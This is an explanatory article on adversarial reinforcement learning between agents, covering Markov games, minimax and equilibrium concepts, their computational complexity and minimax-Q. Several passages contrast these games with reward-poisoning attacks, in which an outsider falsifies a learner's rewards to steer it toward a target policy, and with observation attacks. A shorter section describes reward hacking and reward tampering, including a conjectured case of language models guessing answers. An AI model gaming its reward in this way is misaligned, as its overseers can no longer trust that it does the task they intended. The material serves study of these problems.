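# Adversarial reinforcement learning between agents, and how it differs from attacks on one learner's reward

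## What is a game between learning agents, and what is an attack on a learner's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the agent must learn from noisy samples and without an accurate description of the environment. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and poker, to control robots and, more recently, to fine-tune large language models.

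A learning agent can face two kinds of adversary. One is another player, such as an opponent in Go, whose moves leave the agent worse off. The other is an outsider who makes no moves but falsifies the rewards the agent learns from. How should an agent learn against each kind of adversary, and when does a result about one kind hold for the other?

### One agent and its environment

The usual model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey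 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes the state as "a sufficient summary of the past".

A policy π gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Given the Q-values of the best policy, an agent can achieve the highest expected return by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

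*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a small example, a slippery corridor of three cells, L, M and R. The agent tries to step left or right. The step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps give no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. V(M) is the expected return from M when the agent always steps right. With probability 0.8 the agent receives 1, and with probability 0.2 it is still at M one step later, so V(M) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), which gives 0.976. The same reasoning gives 0.857 at L.

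At M, the Q-value of stepping right is 0.976, and that of stepping left is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.976, or about 0.79. Stepping left still has value because the agent can turn round and come back, but the detour delays the reward, which lowers its discounted value.

A learning agent does not know the 0.8, or where the reward is. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

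Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the step size, r is the reward just received, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. If there are finitely many states and actions and α meets certain conditions, the estimates converge to the Q-values of the best policy, as Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) recount in their survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent learns which outcomes are good only from r.

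Control engineers often write the same problem in terms of costs. A cost is a negative reward, c = −r, so the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost also has the highest expected return, and a theorem about one applies to the other with the sign changed. An adversary trying to lower the return is therefore trying to raise the cost. The literature on attacks also treats the two alike. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, lists manipulation of "reward or cost signals" as reward poisoning.

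### Several agents

A Markov game puts several agents into one environment. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 as the stochastic game, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Michael Littman's 1994 paper for its use in reinforcement learning. The tuple is now (N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, γ), where N is the set of agents and each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and reward function Rᵢ. The transition probabilities P and all the rewards depend on the joint action, which is the list of actions all the agents pick at that step. All the agents see the state and choose their actions at the same time. With one agent, the definition reduces to an MDP.

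Garrido-Merchán traces every difficulty of multi-agent learning to replacing a single action with a list of actions and a single reward with a list of rewards. The most immediate difficulty is that an agent's expected return now depends on every agent's policy, so its best policy is undefined until the others' policies are specified.

A two-agent game is zero-sum if R₂ = −R₁, which means that one agent gains whatever the other loses. Chess and Go are examples. At the opposite extreme, all the agents share one reward, and general-sum games cover everything in between. Definitions of good play against an opponent with opposed aims usually start from the minimax value, the return that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

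The corridor becomes a zero-sum game if we add an opponent at the door between M and R. At each step the opponent either stands aside or blocks, and it loses 1 if the agent gets through. A step right from M succeeds with probability 0.8 when the opponent stands aside and 0.2 when it blocks. M is worth 0.976, as before, against an opponent that always stands aside, 0.909 against one that blocks half the time, and 0.714 against one that always blocks.

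If the opponent keeps to one policy, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. Garrido-Merchán states as a proposition that when the policies of all the other agents are fixed, averaging the transitions and rewards over their actions gives an MDP whose optimal policy is the best response to them. The others may even react to the agent, as long as they follow a fixed rule. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each side 3, mutual defection gives each side 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. An opponent playing tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move, so the agent faces an MDP with two states, "the opponent is about to cooperate" and "the opponent is about to defect". With γ = 0.6, these states are worth 7.81 and 4.69, and the best response is to defect in the first and cooperate in the second, so the agent alternates.

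Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies when the opponent also learns. Suppose the player at the door starts by standing aside and gradually learns to block. The agent's estimate of 0.976 was correct but is now wrong, even though nobody has given the agent false information and the corridor has not changed. The averaged transition probabilities change with the opponent's policy, so the values that Q-learning estimates keep changing too. This problem is called non-stationarity. According to Zhang, Yang and Başar, agents that ignore it and learn as though they were alone may fail to converge except in some special settings, though they can still do well enough in practice.

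### One round of the game and one round of the attack

An opponent in a Markov game can harm the learner only through its own actions. An outside attacker changes the reward the learner receives after acting, but not the action or its consequences. The table compares one round of each.

| Step | Two players in a game | One learner and an outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both players see the state s. | The agent sees the state s. |
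| 2 | They choose actions a₁ and a₂ at the same moment. | The agent chooses an action a. |
| 3 | The environment moves to s′, with probabilities that depend on both actions. | The environment moves to s′, with probabilities that depend on a alone. |
| 4 | The environment produces r₁ and r₂ (in a zero-sum game, r₂ = −r₁). | The environment produces r. |
| 5 | Each player receives its true reward. | The attacker sees r and changes it to r + δ. |
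| 6 | Each learning player updates on its true reward. | The agent updates on r + δ. |

The right-hand column follows the attack on a Q-learner that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker "sits between the environment and the RL agent". It knows the environment and the learning algorithm, can read the agent's current Q-table, and may shift each reward up or down by at most a fixed amount Δ. The attacker chooses a target policy and tries to make the agent adopt it. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, keep the same arrangement but measure the total change to the rewards, which is the sum of |δ| over training, where δ is the change to each reward.

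An attacker can corrupt a learner's reward without breaking into a computer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that learns from the sentiment of users' replies. When it compliments a hostile user, the user answers angrily, and the system converts the anger into a negative reward.

One step of each loop in the corridor shows the difference. The agent is at M, and its step size α is 0.5. Its Q-values, 0.976 for right and 0.79 for left, are correct for a clear door.

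In the game, the opponent blocks the door, so the agent's step right fails. The agent stays at M and receives a reward of 0, so its estimate for stepping right becomes 0.5 × 0.976 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.976, or 0.927. The estimate falls because the door really has become harder to get through.

In the attack, the step succeeds and the environment produces a reward of 1, but the attacker sets δ = −1, so the agent receives 0. Since no further reward is available in R, the agent's estimate for stepping right drops to 0.488, below the 0.79 for stepping left. The agent now prefers to walk away from the door, even though the corridor has not changed and its last step earned the full reward.

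Blocking and subtracting reward also have different effects if they continue. If the opponent blocks at any fixed rate, stepping right is still the better action at M, and a Q-learner that keeps exploring will settle on it. If an attacker keeps subtracting 1 from the reward, the agent has no reason to go anywhere. In a larger game, an opponent can change which action is best, but the new action really is best against that opponent.

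A learning opponent and an outside attacker can both change the distribution of the rewards an agent receives. An attacker does this when δ depends on what the agent has learned so far, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out that the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning then doesn't apply.

### Reward hacking and altered observations

A learner can also optimise the wrong reward when no adversary is present. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the term reward hacking for when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

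The paper's example is a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning only the attic (1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0), although the true reward is lower for the attic (1) than for the other two rooms (2). In general, two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

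Such proxies arise in ordinary ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) names hand-written objectives and rewards inferred from noisy or inconsistent human feedback. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a possible case from language models. If training rewards only a matching final answer, guessing an answer and checking it earns more reward than giving up and just as much as a proper derivation. This explanation is still a conjecture, which a controlled training experiment could test.

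In both reward hacking and reward poisoning, the agent optimises a number that differs from the true reward. In reward hacking, the agent happens upon an error that was in the reward from the start, whereas a poisoner chooses the error and can change it at every step to suit a purpose. Reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the sensor or memory that supplies its own reward, is closest to poisoning, but Skalse and colleagues class it as a special case of reward hacking because the learner itself corrupts the reward.

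Outsiders can also attack what the agent sees. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that most attacks studied in deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) target the state or the agent's observation of it. Relatively few target rewards or actions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the standard model of an attack on an agent's observations. The true state is s, the adversary shows the agent a different state ν(s), the agent acts on ν(s), and the environment moves on from s. For example, a car given a false GPS reading can steer correctly for the reported location and hit a wall. They distinguish this from a two-player Markov game, in which both players see the true state and the opponent's action can change it. In one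 three-state example, an adversary who misreports the states reduces the normally optimal policy's return to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward.

Observation attacks and false rewards also differ in when they work. An observation attack works on an agent that has finished learning. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) describes it as a test-stage attack on a well-trained policy and says it leaves the underlying MDP unchanged. False rewards normally do harm only while the agent is still training on them, unless the agent keeps reading its rewards after training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies models that adapt to a new task from a running record of their own states, actions and rewards, so an attacker can also poison their rewards at test time.

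## What counts as playing well against an opponent with opposed aims?

An agent's best policy depends on its opponent's policy, which the agent usually doesn't know. The standard substitute is the policy whose worst-case outcome is best. A game with one state and two actions per player can show how to find it.

### A two-by-two game

The row player picks a row of a matrix and the column player picks a column at the same time. The entry at that row and column is the amount the row player gains and the column player loses.

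| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the row player always plays row 1, a column player who knows this plays column 2 and wins 1. If the row player always plays row 2, the column player plays column 1 and also wins 1, so a fixed row guarantees the row player only −1.

The row player does better by randomising. Suppose it plays row 1 with probability p. Its expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against column 1, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. This happens at p = 2/5, where both are 0.2. The row player can announce this probability in advance and still expect 0.2, as long as the opponent can't see which row comes up before choosing a column.

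No other mix guarantees as much, so 0.2 is the row player's minimax value. A player who picks each row half the time earns 0.5 against column 1 but 0 against column 2, and so guarantees 0. The exploitability of a policy is the gap between the minimax value and the policy's return against its worst-case opponent:

exploitability(x) = v − min u(x, y)

Here v is the minimax value, u is the row player's expected payoff, and the minimum runs over the opponent's strategies y. Exploitability is 0.2 for the half-and-half mix and 1.2 for either fixed row. Researchers use the same measure to check approximate solutions of larger games. *StratFormer* (2026), for instance, uses a reference strategy with an exploitability below one millionth in a game with 936 information sets (the situations a player can tell apart, given what it can see).

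### Why the order of commitment does not matter

The column player can do the same calculation. If it plays column 1 with probability 2/5, row 1 and row 2 both earn 0.2, so it never concedes more than 0.2 on average. The row player's best guarantee and the column player's best guarantee coincide. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always do, in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

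max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

The strategies x and y may be mixed, meaning random. On the left, the row player commits to a strategy first and the column player replies. On the right, the order is reversed. If the players could not randomise, the order would matter, because in the two-by-two game the left side would be −1 and the right side 1.

The easy half of the theorem is that the left side is never larger than the right, because replying to a known strategy can't be worse than committing first. The other half follows from linear programming, the theory of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The row player wants the largest v for which some p satisfies v ≤ 3p − 1 and v ≤ 1 − 2p. Multiplying the first constraint by 2/5 and the second by 3/5, then adding them, cancels p and leaves v ≤ 0.2, so no mix can guarantee more than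 0.2. The weights 2/5 and 3/5 are also the column player's optimal probabilities. The duality theorem of linear programming ensures that such weights exist for every matrix and that they always form a mixed strategy for the opponent. Linear programming is also a practical way to find optimal strategies, because computers solve linear programs quickly.

### Games with many states

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, showed that a zero-sum Markov game has a value too. The method is to turn each state into a matrix game. Start with any guess V(s′) at the value of each state. For each state s, write down a matrix whose entry for actions a and b is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the game goes next, and take the minimax value, val, of that matrix:

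(TV)(s) = val [ R(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ]

The map T is Shapley's operator. It is the same update that solves a single-agent MDP, except that val replaces the maximum over the agent's own actions.

Applying T repeatedly converges to a single fixed point because T is a contraction: it brings any two guesses closer together. If every entry of a matrix changes by at most d, its minimax value changes by at most d, since each player's old strategy still guarantees within d of what it guaranteed before. Take two guesses V and W that differ by at most d in every state. The matrices built from them differ by at most γd in each entry, so TV and TW also differ by at most γd in every state. Each application therefore multiplies the error by γ or less, and all starting guesses converge to the same fixed point. Shapley's original game had no discount, but it had a chance of at least s of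 ending after every step, so 1 − s took the place of γ (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*).

For example, in the two-by-two game, suppose the players play again if they choose row 1 and column 1 and stop otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.5. Only the top left entry changes, to 2 + 0.5V, so the value of the matrix becomes (1 + 0.5V) / (5 + 0.5V). Starting from V = 0, repeatedly applying this formula gives 0.2, 0.2157 and 0.2169, which converge to about 0.2170. The steps shrink by a factor of about 13, much faster than the guaranteed factor of 2, because the game repeats only about 15% of the time.

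At the fixed point, the row player plays row 1 with probability 0.392, slightly less often than before, even though row 1 has become more valuable. The column player now uses column 1 less because it is more dangerous, and row 1 loses against column 2.

A player who uses the optimal mix for each state's matrix on every visit to that state plays the whole game optimally. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, states the corresponding minimax theorem and notes that it holds whether the players choose from all policies or only from stationary ones, which depend only on the current state. Remembering the entire history therefore gives an opponent no advantage against an optimal stationary policy. Some games don't need randomness. In the corridor with an opponent at the door, the agent should step right and the opponent should always block, whatever each expects of the other, so the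 minimax value at M is the 0.714 computed earlier.

The number of iterations needed to get the error below ε grows like log(1/ε) / (1 − γ), which is small at γ = 0.5 and enormous when γ is extremely close to 1. Farina describes the zero-sum problem as open in general but tractable for approximate solutions when γ stays away from 1. For games in which players take turns and the score is the long-run average reward, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) cites an algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time.

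### Nash equilibrium, and what it loses outside zero-sum games

A minimax strategy is defined by the payoff it guarantees, while a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In symbols, uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ, where π₋ᵢ* stands for the other players' policies. An ε-equilibrium allows a gain of up to ε.

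Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. A. M. Fink and M. Takahashi extended the result in 1964 to discounted Markov games with stationary policies. In Farina's version of the proof, all players adjust their policies at once, each shifting probability towards actions whose Q-value exceeds the value of the state. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some set of policies unchanged. Under those policies, no action has a Q-value above the value of its state. Since each player faces an ordinary MDP when the others' policies are fixed, no player can gain by changing policy alone.

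In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of minimax strategies. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, with the first player maximising u and the second minimising it. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

Each step holds because one of the four strategies is a best response to its partner. The chain ends where it began, so all four numbers are equal, which makes (x, y′) and (x′, y) equilibria as well. The players therefore don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play. The strategy x also guarantees the first player at least u(x, y) against any opponent, because y is the opponent's best reply to x.

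None of this survives when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Take two drivers who meet at a crossing, with the row driver's payoff first in each cell:

| | Wait | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the row driver goes, the column driver waits, and the row driver earns 7. In another, the roles are reversed and the row driver earns 2. In a third, each driver waits with probability 2/3 and the row driver earns about 4.67 on average. If each driver plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both go and get 0. Going is an equilibrium strategy, but it guarantees only 0, while waiting guarantees 2. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) concludes that, outside two-player zero-sum games, there is no compelling theoretical reason to compute one Nash equilibrium and keep playing it.

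### Shared signals and first movers

Other solution concepts change what the players can do before they act. A correlated equilibrium assumes a shared source of randomness, such as a traffic light, that selects an action for each player from a known joint distribution and shows each player only their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying their signal. At the crossing, suppose the light selects "both wait", "row goes" and "column goes" with probability 1/3 each. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting earns 4 on average and going earns 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other is waiting. Both obey, and each earns 5 on average, more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

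A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. Each player decides whether to follow the advice before hearing it, and the only alternative is to ignore it and choose independently. Suppose a device for rock-paper-scissors tells both players "rock", both "paper" or both "scissors", with equal probability. Following the advice earns 0, and any fixed choice against an opponent who follows it also earns 0 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who has just heard "rock" would do better to play paper. Garrido-Merchán warns that learning algorithms with low regret are often said to reach correlated equilibria when they reach only coarse ones.

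In two-player zero-sum games the difference matters little, because each player's marginal strategy in any coarse correlated equilibrium is a minimax strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each player's marginal strategy is to choose uniformly among the three moves.

A Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that one player, the leader, can commit to a policy, and that the other sees the commitment and best-responds. At the crossing, a driver who can visibly commit to going gets a payoff of 7. In the two-by-two game, committing first to the 2/5 mix does not lower the row player's expected payoff, as the minimax theorem implies. A designer who fixes a learning algorithm before an attacker studies it is in the leader's position.

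### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a fast way to find one. PPAD is a class of problems of this kind, in which a solution certainly exists. Each can be reduced to a search through an exponentially large collection of paths: given one end of one path, find another end. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve every other problem in the class in polynomial time too. Two groups proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of one-shot games are much easier to find, because their conditions are linear in the joint distribution and can be solved with a linear program.

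Adding states removes that advantage. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that even approximate coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find if the policy must be stationary. This holds even with two players and a discount factor of 1/2. Their proof builds a game out of a circuit. A few states represent each gate, and the probability of a certain action in a state represents a wire's value. They set the rewards so that the players are in equilibrium only if every gate computes approximately correctly, and finding wire values that meet this condition is already PPAD-hard.

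Their games are turn-based, with only one player acting in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and coarse correlated and Nash equilibria are the same. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is still PPAD-complete in games where the two concepts differ, so the hardness is not just that of computing Nash equilibria. In these games, both players affect the rewards and one player controls all the transitions.

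Both papers prove this outright for equilibria that hold from every state. For the weaker requirement that nobody gains on average over the starting state, hardness at a constant level of accuracy depends on a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, and *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) lists the preprint, dated September 25, 2026. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the announced proof covers the original, stronger form of the conjecture, but still assumes the conjecture for its own hardness result.

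These problems are hard because the policy must be stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state. If it may also depend on the time step, an algorithm can find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time by working backwards from a distant final step and solving one small game per state at each step. The resulting policy prescribes different behaviour on different visits to the same state.

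### A team against one adversary

Some games have two opposed sides but more than two players. Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails. The team scores 1 if the teammates match each other and the adversary picks the opposite, and 0 otherwise. If the teammates can't communicate or share a random signal, the highest average score they can guarantee (the max-min value) is 1/4, which they get by each tossing a fair coin. If the adversary commits to a strategy first, the lowest average it can hold them to (the min-max value) is 1/2. It does this by tossing a fair coin, and the teammates then both choose heads and win half the time. The two values differ, so the minimax theorem doesn't hold here. It requires each side to be able to randomise over its joint actions, which independent teammates can't do. A shared coin toss, hidden from the adversary, would raise the team's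 guarantee to 1/2.

The best guarantee for independent teammates is the team-maxmin value, and finding a strategy that achieves it is NP-hard. A Nash equilibrium is easier to find. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) places that problem in CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD, when the required precision is exponentially fine. For Markov games, *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds approximate stationary equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε. Each teammate repeatedly takes a small step to improve the team's return while the adversary best-responds, and a linear program then computes the adversary's equilibrium policy. The running time grows with the sum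 of the teammates' numbers of actions instead of their product. The equilibrium it finds may still be much worse for the team than the team-maxmin value. Adding a second adversary makes finding a Nash equilibrium harder. The 2026 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues shows that the problem is PPAD-complete with two players on each side.

### Is minimax play too cautious?

In the two-by-two game, the 2/5 mix earns exactly 0.2 against every opponent, however badly the opponent plays. Against an opponent who always plays column 2, the row player could earn 1 a round by always playing row 2. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* makes the same criticism using rock-paper-scissors, where it seems perverse to keep playing paper only a third of the time after an opponent has played rock a thousand times in a row. In experiments reported in *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), the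 minimax strategy gained nothing extra against one weak fixed opponent, while a standard learning algorithm exploited that opponent from the start.

Exploiting an opponent makes a player exploitable too. Someone who has played column 2 a thousand times can switch to column 1, and a row player who has settled on row 2 then loses 1 a round. Partial exploitation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Playing row 1 with probability 0.3 earns 0.4 against column 2, twice the minimax value, but guarantees only −0.1. The tradeoff can be better in other games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that a player who best-responds to a model of the opponent, while allowing some probability that the opponent will play its own best reply, can become much less exploitable and give up only a little of the gain.

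Over a long match, the row player can do better still by limiting its total risk. Suppose it is willing to fall behind minimax play by 0.03 in total. Lowering the probability of row 1 by d gains 2d if the opponent plays column 2 and loses 3d if it plays column 1. The row player starts with d = 0.01, which would lose 0.03 against column 1, and then adds whatever it gains to the amount it is prepared to lose. Against an opponent who always plays column 2, that amount grows by two thirds each round, and from the ninth round it is large enough for the row player to play row 2 with certainty. If the opponent switches, the row player may lose its accumulated gains, but its expected total never falls more than 0.03 below what minimax play would have earned. With no allowance, it could never depart from minimax play, since playing row 1 with any probability other than 2/5 earns less than 0.2 against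 one of the columns.

The algorithm in *Best of Both Worlds* achieved a similar balance in experiments. It began exploiting the weak opponent later than the standard learning algorithm, but then gained at a comparable rate. Against an opponent playing close to the minimax strategy, the new algorithm made a profit while the standard one steadily lost money.

The objection is right about a player who always uses a minimax strategy, however the opponent plays, but it doesn't show that profiting from weak opponents requires giving up more than a little of the guarantee. The objection is stronger in large games, where nobody knows the exact minimax strategy or value. For games such as no-limit Texas hold 'em, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) proposes guaranteeing the worst-case payoff of the player's approximate strategy instead of the game's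 value. A player can then exploit opponents without falling below that payoff, but a worse approximation gives a lower guarantee.

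## How can agents learn such strategies by trial and error?

Linear programming and Shapley's operator require the payoffs and transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. The agent must work towards a minimax strategy from the rewards it receives, often while its opponent is learning too.

### Minimax-Q

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced minimax-Q, which adapts Q-learning to two-player zero-sum games. Unlike Q-learning, minimax-Q keeps a table entry Q(s, a, o) for each combination of a state s, the agent's action a and the opponent's action o, and it computes a state's value by solving a matrix game, as Shapley's operator does.

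The agent starts with every Q(s, a, o) and every state value V(s) equal to 1, a policy π that picks all actions with equal probability, and a step size α of 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. With a small fixed probability, pick an action uniformly at random, to keep exploring. Otherwise draw an action from π for the current state s.
2. Observe the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s′, and correct one entry of the table: Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γV(s′)].
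3. Treat the entries for s as a matrix game. Use a linear program to find the action probabilities π(s, a) that give the largest v for which Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every o, where the sum runs over the agent's actions a.
4. Set V(s) to v and lower α slightly.

In the version of the two-by-two game that continues only after row 1 and column 1, with γ = 0.5, the row player's table might start with just the immediate payoffs. V is then 0.2, and the player picks row 1 with probability 0.4. If the players choose row 1 and column 1, the row player receives 2 and the game continues, so the target is 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.1. With α = 0.5, the entry rises from 2 to 2.05. This raises V to 0.208 and lowers the probability of picking row 1 to 0.396. Further updates bring V towards 0.217 and the probability towards 0.392, the values calculated earlier.

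An ordinary Q-learner keeps only one number per row, averaged over the columns the opponent has chosen, and plays the row with the higher number. It can only learn to play a fixed row, which guarantees only −1.

Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. According to his *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that it does. As with Q-learning, convergence requires the agent to keep trying every combination of state and actions, but the opponent chooses one of the two actions in each combination. Littman acknowledges in the retrospective that an uncooperative opponent can keep the agent out of much of the state space during training, and the agent may then play very badly if it reaches those states later.

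### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a small soccer game between two players on a 4-by-5 grid. On each turn, both players choose a direction or stand still, and the two moves happen in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point, and the discount factor is 0.9. An attacker has to randomise, because a clever defender can block any fixed choice indefinitely.

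Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. For each algorithm, one policy trained against a player that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same kind.

Each policy then played against the random player, a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger. Littman produced each challenger by freezing the policy and training a new Q-learner against it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

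| Policy | Against the random player | Against the hand-built player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against a random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against a random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner had the best record against the first two opponents but won none of about 1,200 games against its challenger. Littman found that its defence happened to be perfect against the hand-built player. Each policy was trained only once, so the results in the middle column are partly luck. The zeros against the challengers result from Q-learning's deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. A true minimax policy would have broken even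 with its challenger. The two minimax-Q policies did worse, which Littman attributes to training for too few steps (a million) to converge.

Critics later asked why the policies should be frozen. An agent that keeps adapting might not need to randomise, because it could correct any habit that an opponent started to exploit. The 1994 paper had already given one reason to freeze them: an opponent could lead an adapting agent to learn a poor policy and then take advantage of it. Like a reward poisoner, that opponent would influence what the agent learns, but it would do so through its own moves, without falsifying any rewards.

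### Why simpler methods go round in circles

An obvious way to train an agent is to repeatedly replace its policy with a best response to that policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new policy always beats the previous one, but each has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Let one player choose a number x to minimise f(x, y) = xy while the other chooses y to maximise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so gradient descent-ascent with step size η updates both players at once by

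x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx

With η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the players spiral outward:

| Step | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.4375 | 1.5 | 1.56 |

Each update moves (x, y) in the direction (−y, x), which is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to (x, y), so the new point is further from the equilibrium. Expanding the squares shows that each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². A smaller step size η slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

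The extragradient method fixes this by having each player take a trial step, work out the slope there, then return to the starting point and use that slope for the real step. On this game, each real step multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. From (1, 0) with η = 0.5, the players move to (0.75, 0.5) and then to (0.3125, 0.75), at distances of 0.90 and 0.81. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) recount in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the method converges in all two-player zero-sum matrix games, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. However, the method needs exact slopes, and a player who sees only its own payoffs must estimate them.

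### Fictitious play

An older fix is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player chooses a best response to how often the opponent has taken each action over the whole game history. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in zero-sum games these frequencies converge to the set of equilibria.

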